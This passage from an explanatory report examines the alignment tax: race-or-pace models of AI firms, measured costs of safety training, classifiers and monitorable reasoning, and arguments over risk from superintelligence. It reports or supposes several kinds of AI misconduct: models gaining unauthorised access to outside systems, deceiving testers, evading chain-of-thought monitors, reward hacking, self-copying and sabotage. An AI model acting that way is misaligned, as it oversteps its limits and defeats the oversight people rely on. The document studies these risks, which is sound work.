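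### Racing and pacing

Companies can also watch one another and change speed at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximising firms would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

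At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. During a pause, the systems already built remain risky until safety catches up.

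Four more symbols describe what is at stake:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress.
- β is the smaller rate at which they shrink with its rival's progress.
- *r* is the rate at which the firms discount future profits.
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. A hazard of 0.1 a year means a chance of about 10 per cent over one year.

The model has no separate cost for aligning a system, but 1 − *g* acts as a tax on time, because a firm that stays level with safety advances at speed *g* instead of 1. The firm takes twice as long to reach any given capability at *g* = 0.5, and 11 per cent longer at *g* = 0.9.

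Suppose first that the hazard is constant, so that crossing the threshold by any distance brings the same λ. If both firms start level with safety and pace themselves forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and nothing goes wrong. Each unit of current profit then represents a total value of 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes, and the value is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

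λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. A leading firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because it loses its own growth and also keeps losing business to its rival. These two amounts are the model's cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not.

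Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in their illustrations. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1 at *g* = 0.5, but only 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9. With a hazard of 0.15, firms would race when safety advances at half speed, and could either race or pace when it advances at nine tenths. At *g* = 0.95, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and firms would only pace. Unlike a small cost in money, a smaller time tax makes restraint on pace easier, because firms don't have to slow down as much.

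In the middle region, the firms' choice resembles a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down and then racing again is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 times for racing from the start. The leader therefore races, even though both firms would do better if each expected the other to settle at the safe pace.

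If *r* + λ is less than α, this middle region also has equilibria in which the firms take turns racing above the safety threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation between rivals may therefore increase their profits without making anyone else safe.

### When the danger is low

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Either firm can guarantee itself the value of racing by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough that *r* + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), perpetual racing is the only outcome from a level start. This threshold is 5 for α = 2 and β = 1.

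An alignment method could therefore help or hinder restraint on pace. If it speeds up safety progress, *g* rises and the cutoffs fall. If it only makes unsafe development less dangerous, λ falls and may drop below the cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9, for example, reducing the hazard from 0.15 to 0.05 removes the pacing equilibrium. Firms that then race forever face about a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, but they would have faced none by keeping to the safe pace at the higher hazard.

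The firms accept this risk because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A government would probably count more of those losses than a firm does, so its cutoffs should be lower. But it might also place a higher value on staying ahead.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

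With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress rules out universal racing. The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises by κ for each unit of distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that the cutoffs for κ stay above zero however close *g* gets to 1. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, with the cutoffs for κ calculated from their equations.

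| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Cutoffs for a constant hazard λ | Cutoffs for κ when the hazard rises with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.90 and 7.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2.19 and 4.75 |
| approaching 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 4 |

At κ = 3, racing and pacing are both equilibria in every row. At κ = 1.5, the firms race however fast safety advances. The paper gives no formula for the limits in the last row, but they follow from its equations. A firm that races for *t* years gets (1 − *g*)*t* above the threshold, so its hazard is κ(1 − *g*)*t*. When *g* is close to 1, the effect on the value of racing is about the same as that of a constant hazard of κ(1 − *g*)/(*r* − α + β). Setting this equal to (1 − *g*)(α − β) and then to (1 − *g*)α gives the two limits:

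κ = (α − β)(*r* − α + β) and κ = α(*r* − α + β).

The factor 1 − *g* cancels because the benefit and the danger of racing shrink together. When safety almost keeps up, a firm gains little by going faster, but it also takes little extra risk. Whether a small time tax can end a race therefore depends on whether getting slightly ahead of safety is already dangerous or becomes dangerous only as the gap widens. The model does not settle this, and the paper offers no data on it.

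Faster safety progress delays the harm even if the firms keep racing. At κ = 3, a race that starts level with safety has about a 98 per cent chance of ending in disaster within five years if *g* = 0.9, and about a 31 per cent chance if *g* = 0.99.

### Hidden capabilities

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L*, during which a new system is invisible to the rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. In the equilibrium they construct for intermediate risk, both firms pace until one detects a violation, after which both race forever. This equilibrium exists only if the lag is short enough.

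For a constant hazard, their equations give the longest lag that pacing can survive. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.9, that lag is about 18 days at a hazard of 0.11 a year, four months at 0.15, and 13 months at 0.19. Above the higher cutoff of 0.2, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would not want to race alone even in secret. Below the lower cutoff of 0.1, pacing fails however short the lag is.

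A small improvement in safety progress can greatly extend the time available for detection. At a hazard of 0.15, raising *g* from 0.90 to 0.92 lengthens the longest tolerable lag from four months to almost a year. At 0.925, pacing is sustainable at any lag. Such an improvement, like a lower tax in the compliance condition, lets the parties manage with weaker monitoring, though the exact figures assume a constant hazard that both firms know. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither can raise *g* by spending more on alignment or lower it by moving researchers to other work.

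Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator. *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, finds that the danger is greater when teams know more about each other. The two models differ in what a team can do with the information. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use the information to decide how much risk to take but cannot punish a rival that neglects safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so they can respond to a violation as soon as they see it, which gives each firm a reason not to commit one.

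## How large is the alignment tax in current systems?

The examples so far have used hypothetical alignment taxes of 2, 10 or 40 per cent. Measurements on real systems range from a gain in performance to the loss of about half a model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The results depend on the technique, the model, the test and the baseline.

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a single model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines the tax as the drop in the model's score on a set of general tests. But a country worried about a rival cheating needs to compare the aligned model with the best unaligned system the rival could build with the same resources.

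### Training from human feedback

Some early measurements showed almost no tax on large models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested one of the simplest techniques, a prompt. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question, so that the model would continue in the same way. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the two largest. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly reduced accuracy for models of all sizes, though changes in formatting affected the score much more. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment work might still carry a large tax.

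OpenAI used a more intensive method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the remedy Leike described, mixing in some of the original training data, partly made up for the lost performance. The score for choosing a sensible ending to a passage rose above GPT-3's, but scores for reading comprehension and translation stayed below. A simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour, worked less well. It never fully restored the reading scores, and it removed much of the improvement from human feedback.

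The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used about 1.6 per cent as much computation as GPT-3's original training. Leike's guess for the whole development tax was higher because it also covered labour.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to be harmless as well as helpful. The training lowered small models' scores on a wide range of tests, an effect Bai and colleagues call severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their counterparts without this training when given only the question, and equally well when first given a few solved examples. This suggests that part of the gain came from recognising what kind of answer was wanted, which a model without the training can also pick up from examples. Bai and colleagues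 warn that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

### When alignment raises a product's value

The alignment tax can be negative when measured by what customers want, which test scores leave out. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 per cent of the time, and they preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company that wanted to please these judges could therefore use a model less than a hundredth of the size, which would cost far less to run. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

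Companies have reason to do alignment work that improves their products even without a treaty. A rule matters only for the parts of alignment that customers do not reward, and those parts can conflict with the profitable ones. Bai and colleagues used separate sets of human judgements for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that had learned to recognise only one of these qualities did much worse than chance at recognising the other, because a refusal can be harmless but unhelpful, while a good answer to a dangerous question is helpful but harmful. Larger models coped better with both at once, but the conflict did not disappear.

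### Safety training for reasoning models

Later experiments found larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable responses. They compared two datasets, SafeChain, in which the responses contained long reasoning, and DirectRefusal, in which they contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

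| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points, nearly a third of what it had gained from reasoning training. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors, so the development tax was close to zero even though the performance tax was large.

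The SafeChain figure is less precise than it looks. One of the three tests is a mathematics exam with only 30 problems, and the model solved three fewer after safety training, which accounts for almost half of the fall in the average.

Results for other models varied. On the science test alone, SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1 point, but the model's harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

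Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so the data resembled DeepSeek32B's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on this idea by rewriting safety examples to match the style of the model being trained, and reports a better balance between safety and reasoning.

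The same technique can also reduce one model's performance much more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an alignment method with adjustable strength. Raising the setting from 0 to 2 lowered one model's score on school mathematics from 82 to 66 per cent, but another's only from 57 to 55. Both models scored higher on a test of truthfulness.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and notes that methods for reducing it still left a slight loss. At least one result contradicts the claim that a loss is inevitable. A model trained with the *QA-LIGN* (2025) method scored about 4 per cent higher on school mathematics than the version without safety training, and matched or beat it on two other reasoning tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),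 a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Protection against misuse

Huang and colleagues counted harmful answers to users' harmful requests, so their experiment mainly measures the tax from preventing misuse. A model that helps a burglar who asks for help may be perfectly aligned with its user in Christiano's narrow sense, and a model could still pursue a goal of its own even if it refused all such requests.

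Some of the most exact measurements of the alignment tax also concern misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor conversations for attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's own safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

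*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computation. A simple detector screens every conversation by reading internal signals that the model already produces as it writes, and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation used by Claude Opus 4. The share would be higher for a smaller model guarded by the same classifier.

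In a one-month trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38 per cent. But the older type of system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused 0.073 per cent, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. An intermediate design refused 0.036 per cent but needed eight times as much computation as the final one.

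The cheaper system was also harder to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no single method that got answers to all eight dangerous test questions.

If the extra computation were the only burden, a model guarded by the first version would have been 81 per cent efficient in Christiano's terms, and one guarded by the later version 99 per cent. The safeguard would then have gone, in about a year, from below to well above the 90 per cent he thought society could probably manage. But a classifier that detects weapons information offers little protection against a loss of control, because a model could copy itself to another computer or sabotage a safety experiment without mentioning a weapon.

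A technique aimed more directly at a model's own tendencies also appears to carry a low alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to the text from which a model first learns, so that the model is more inclined to behave well before any later safety training. The reported effect on general ability is marginal. The paper also counts the difficulty of fitting a method into a developer's existing process as part of the tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to fit in and do little harm to general ability.

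### The cost of reasoning that people can check

Overseers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, if that reasoning stays legible. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong ones, so that the checker would learn to resist deception. People working under time pressure also became better at checking the correct solutions.

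Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, point out that a model trained to write solutions that a weaker system can check is less accurate than one trained only to be correct. They propose training one model to find the right answer and a second to rewrite the first model's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. If this works, developers pay for a second model but keep the accuracy of the first.

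OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) identifies an alignment tax that developers can choose to accept when they deploy a system. In its tests, a monitor read a model's reasoning and tried to detect behaviour such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor's score was the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that caught 80 per cent and cleared 90 per cent would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while random guessing would score 0.25. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers.

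*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which can reach similar ability and is easier to monitor but needs more computation for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Spending it on the large model instead would give slightly more ability and much less monitorability. The comparison covers mathematics, science and programming, uses one training run for each model size, and does not count the extra time users wait.

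Other training choices may reduce performance more. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's capability and how easily others could monitor it. After training on instruction-following, one small model became highly monitorable but performed substantially worse.

### The price of a technique and the price of an aligned system

Each of these figures is the cost of a single technique. The cost of an aligned system would include everything needed to make sure it pursues the intended goals, and nobody has shown that any current technique is enough. Ouyang and colleagues describe their models as neither fully aligned nor fully safe, and acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. If more capable systems need methods that researchers have yet to invent, today's figures cover only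 part of the total cost.

The usual comparison with the raw model can also hide an alignment tax. Suppose a raw model scores 60 on a test of useful work. After training for helpfulness alone it would score 75, and after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness it scores 72. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 12 points, but a developer that ignored harmlessness would still be 3 points ahead. Bai and colleagues trained some models for helpfulness alone and found that people could push them into harmful behaviour far more easily. But the gains they report on standard tests are relative to the raw models, which few companies would sell as assistants.

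This problem is smaller for classifiers, because a careless developer could run the same model without them. It is larger for legible reasoning. Guan and colleagues list new designs that do not reason in words among the possible threats to monitoring. If such a design proved much more efficient, a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable would give up the extra efficiency, and no one can measure how much that is until someone builds the design.

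These experiments also leave out most of the time tax. The minutes spent training on a finished dataset do not include the months that researchers may spend looking for a method that works, or the delay when a developer pauses training or withholds a release. A loss of 7 points on an exam also does not translate directly into lost income or military advantage. Leike's conversion into computing power would make such results easier to compare with the 1 per cent overhead of a classifier.

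Some of the figures may instead be too high. Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simplified process with 1,000 examples, and a developer with more data and staff could probably lose less accuracy. Anthropic's researchers later cut the overhead of its classifiers by a factor of more than 20.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than restraint on method requires. Governments could probably require some known safeguards with an alignment tax of a few per cent or less, but such a rule would not guarantee that the systems it permitted were aligned.

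| Technique | Measured cost | What it bought | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for GPT-3, from Ouyang and colleagues | 1.6% of GPT-3's training computation; some lower test scores | Answers that people preferred 85% of the time | Whether good behaviour would last in far more capable systems |
| Safety training for s1.1-32B, from Huang and colleagues | 7 or 31 points of accuracy | A fall in harmful answers from 60% to 31% or 1% | Whether the model has unintended goals |
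| Later classifiers, from Anthropic | About 1% more computation; 0.05% of queries refused | Strong resistance to jailbreaks about weapons | Protection against loss of control |
| A smaller model with longer reasoning, from OpenAI | More computation and slightly less ability | Reasoning that is easier to monitor | Waiting time, and the value of designs that do not reason in words |

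## Why might the tax be high for more capable systems?

All the measurements above come from systems that people can still test, correct and withdraw. Researchers who expect a high alignment tax think people will lose these abilities once AI becomes more capable than its overseers, and that today's methods will then stop working. If they are right, a rule that permits only aligned systems could impose little burden for years and then a very heavy one just when the rule matters most.

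### Why careful work takes longer

Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) estimates that a careful project needs at least 50 per cent more time than a reckless one. The careful project in this comparison is still far from safe, since it needs only a better than 25 per cent chance of success.

Yudkowsky measures the tax in serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that must happen in sequence. If safety adds 12 months of work, and 8 of those months are spent on tests that each depend on the previous result, then ten times as many staff could cut the other 4 months to about 12 days, but the project would still finish more than 8 months late. In the earlier race, the leader needed 18 months and its rival would finish in month 24. A 50 per cent delay would mean the leader finished in month 27, three months after its rival.

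Much of the delay comes from shortcuts the careful team refuses to take. It turns down fast designs that its staff cannot understand. It has people approve every major decision, which limits the system to their speed. When something odd happens, it stops to find out why instead of patching the fault and carrying on. It also has to overbuild, because nobody knows beforehand which part will fail. Engineers could have strengthened the O-rings, the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, but only if they had known to worry about them.

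This makes a time tax of zero hard to believe, even if alignment turns out to be easy in principle. It supports the 50 per cent figure much less, because many of Yudkowsky's examples assume software that engineers design and inspect part by part. Developers now train models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, so they skip much of that inspection and lack the assurance it would give.

Christiano responds to a rising tax by looking for methods whose cost does not grow with a system's ability. In iterated amplification, which he proposed in the late 2010s, a person works with several copies of the current model to train a slightly better one, and copies of that model help to train the next. This is one approach to the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. A solution would remove the rising relative cost of human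 checks. For example, an AI checker that always costs a tenth as much as the work it checks keeps the tax at 10 per cent however cheap the work becomes.

The risk of failure builds up, however, when each generation of AI has to align the next. If each generation has an independent 99 per cent chance of passing on its alignment, ten generations all succeed about 90 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent that falls to 60 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much of it starts to break down once models are far beyond human ability. It would support Christiano's view if overseers kept catching the same share of failures over several generations without needing a larger share of the computation. If they needed a larger share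 of the computation each time, that would point towards Yudkowsky's view.

### Failures that nobody can correct

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes a broader case, listing many reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to kill everyone. He would accept a system that had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people while doing something powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI, but he thinks present methods can't meet even that standard.

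Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot let a system attempt something lethal and correct it afterwards, so they must train it while it is still too weak to do great harm and rely on its good behaviour lasting as it grows stronger. But a stronger system has options that a weaker one lacked. Developers cannot observe what a model would do with a realistic chance to overpower them while it has no such chance. In the coin game described at the start, researchers exposed the wrong goal by moving the coin, and the agent's mistake did no harm. With a sufficiently powerful system, the equivalent test, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", could be fatal.

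Deception makes the problem worse, because a system that can fool its testers may behave well only when it expects to be tested. Yudkowsky guesses that the ability to deceive appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If so, about half of those problems would first arise in systems that can already hide them. A sudden jump in ability could also cause many safeguards to fail at once.

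Staying with weak systems would keep the tax low, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not keep anyone safe for long. He expects five more developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thinks restraint by the most powerful developers would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

Other researchers think developers will have many chances to learn. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, told Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail repeatedly and recover. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, since models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly. Leike, who now leads a research team at Anthropic, also thinks developers can improve safeguards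 step by step as models advance. But he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI will reach a point where a failure is both hidden and irreversible. Smooth progress helps because each model resembles the last, so earlier tests remain more informative. But even if a system's abilities rise gradually, its options could change abruptly once it can defeat its overseers.

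Hubinger hopes to prepare for that day with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can practise detecting and repairing the fault. Yudkowsky allows that such work could help, provided researchers foresee the right problems, reproduce them in the right form and find repairs that still work in stronger systems. Researchers can already test the last condition. The case for learning by trial and error would be stronger if repairs kept working, unchanged, through several generations of models, especially if they also removed faults nobody had planted, and weaker if repairs failed after each jump in ability.

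### When no current method is enough

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the stronger claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare).

On this view, the alignment tax for superintelligence is effectively unlimited for now. If an unaligned superintelligence would cost $100 billion, a developer could not get an aligned one for $110 billion or even $1 trillion, because nobody knows what to spend the money on. Until somebody found a method, a rule that permits only aligned systems would therefore restrain the pace of development, which MIRI openly asks for.

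Partial success at alignment would not lower the tax proportionately. On their book's website, under the heading *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a carefully designed AI could tolerate some error and still produce an excellent future. But an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time today need not lead to an outcome that is 95 per cent good. In Christiano's simple model, a system with 95 per cent safety leaves its user with 95 per cent of the output. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to estimating the safety figure from present behaviour, since the same system might leave its user with nothing once it could take everything.

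A tax that is unlimited now could still become small. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work, and thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to ReLU, a very simple formula for the units of a neural network that works much better than the complicated one most researchers used for decades before ReLU became popular. He is pessimistic about finding the equivalent ideas for alignment in time, so nearly all of the tax he expects comes from the search for them. A government could agree with him and still expect the tax to become small eventually, but it would need restraint on the pace of AI development to allow time for that search.

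Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint still has some force. If a theory predicts disaster only at a level of ability that no AI has reached, good behaviour below that level is hardly evidence against it.

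Some researchers treat the behaviour of present models as evidence. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even with no further progress on alignment. Greenblatt's view implies a tax that is high but limited. He thinks the risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and could fall to 7 per cent with large investments in safety and the political will to coordinate internationally.

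### A tax that rises and falls

The tax can be low for today's chatbots, very high for the first superintelligence and low again later. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) represents this as a curve showing, for each level of capability, how much developers must have spent on safety in total to avert the danger, as a percentage of what they have spent on capability. This measure includes the research needed to discover the safe method, which a comparison of the prices of two finished systems would leave out.

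How the tax changes as systems become more capable depends on the problem. Engineers can solve some problems once and reuse the solution with little extra effort, as they do with codes that correct errors in noisy signals. Computer security requires ongoing work because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to combine the two patterns, with the tax peaking while people are still learning how to make the technology safe, then falling to a lower, permanent level. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

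To illustrate what such a curve could mean for developers, suppose the required tax is 5 per cent today, peaks at 60 per cent and then falls.

| Stage | Total spent on capability | Required tax | Total safety spending required | Safety spending per extra $1 of capability since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion | – |
| Approaching the peak | $200 billion | 20% | $40 billion | $0.35 |
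| Peak | $400 billion | 60% | $240 billion | $1.00 |
| After the peak | $1,600 billion | 20% | $320 billion | $0.07 |
| Mature technology | $6,400 billion | 8% | $512 billion | $0.04 |

The last column shows why raising the tax to 60 per cent is harder than that figure suggests. The tax is an average over all past spending, so to raise it from 20 to 60 per cent, developers must spend as much on safety as on capability throughout the rise. If a breakthrough took them to the peak with only $40 billion of safety work done, they would be $200 billion short. With a total budget of $100 billion a year, they would have to stop all capability work for two years to catch up.

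Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the tax's peak probably matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent tax is. Suppose the required tax reduced the value of a country's position by the same percentage as the tax itself. At 5 per cent, modest monitoring would satisfy the earlier compliance condition, but at 60 per cent no monitoring could satisfy it unless offenders lost what they gained. A treaty that was easy to sign early on could therefore collapse when the tax peaked.

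A low tax today is weak evidence about the peak, because the tax could start low whether it later stays low or soars. Suppose a government thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, and that the chance of a tax as low as today's is 90 per cent if the tax will stay low and 80 per cent if it will soar. Seeing the low tax should lower its probability of a steep rise only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Measurements on successive generations of systems would be better evidence. A tax of 5, 9 and then 16 per cent on three generations would be a warning, while three readings of 5 per cent would be mildly reassuring, though they could not rule out a sudden peak.

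The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk. The curves lie close together for problems that engineers understand well, but he suggests that they may be far apart for AI. If limiting the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent required a peak tax of 20 per cent, and limiting it to 1 per cent required a peak tax of 60 per cent, two governments that agreed on the facts but accepted different levels of risk could want very different rules. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sets a stricter standard than either. According to Transformer, he thinks AI companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks that society accepts from nuclear reactors.

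### The cost of showing that a system is aligned

A developer might build an aligned system cheaply without being able to prove that it is aligned. Under a rule that permits only aligned systems, the developer must also pay for the proof, which could cost more than the alignment.

If a system passes every one of *n* independent tests, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. At $100 a test, those 3 million tests would cost $300 million. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the system did not behave differently when it recognised a test.

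Anthropic found in 2026 that its tests had not resembled real use closely enough. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems through an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the exercise as a simulation. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to design tests that represent how a model behaves in real use, and gives this as one reason to pace AI development.

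A system can also become both better aligned and harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but less monitorable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier model. A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability is falling too. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, the second will appear to misbehave half as often. OpenAI does not report a drop of that kind in the share of cases caught, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to try. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. It also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves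 tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power, though it gives no figure.

Competition could make it even harder to prove that a system is aligned. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a more efficient design, the looped Transformer, in Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

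Developers could show that the work of proving models aligned was manageable by publishing, before each release, how often they expected the model to misbehave in use, and then comparing the forecast with what happened. Accurate forecasts for several increasingly capable models would be good evidence that the tax is low. More surprises like Anthropic's would suggest that nobody yet knows how high it is.

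### Letting AI do the alignment research

AI systems might lower the tax by doing alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks in language models with minimal human help. In a larger experiment in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

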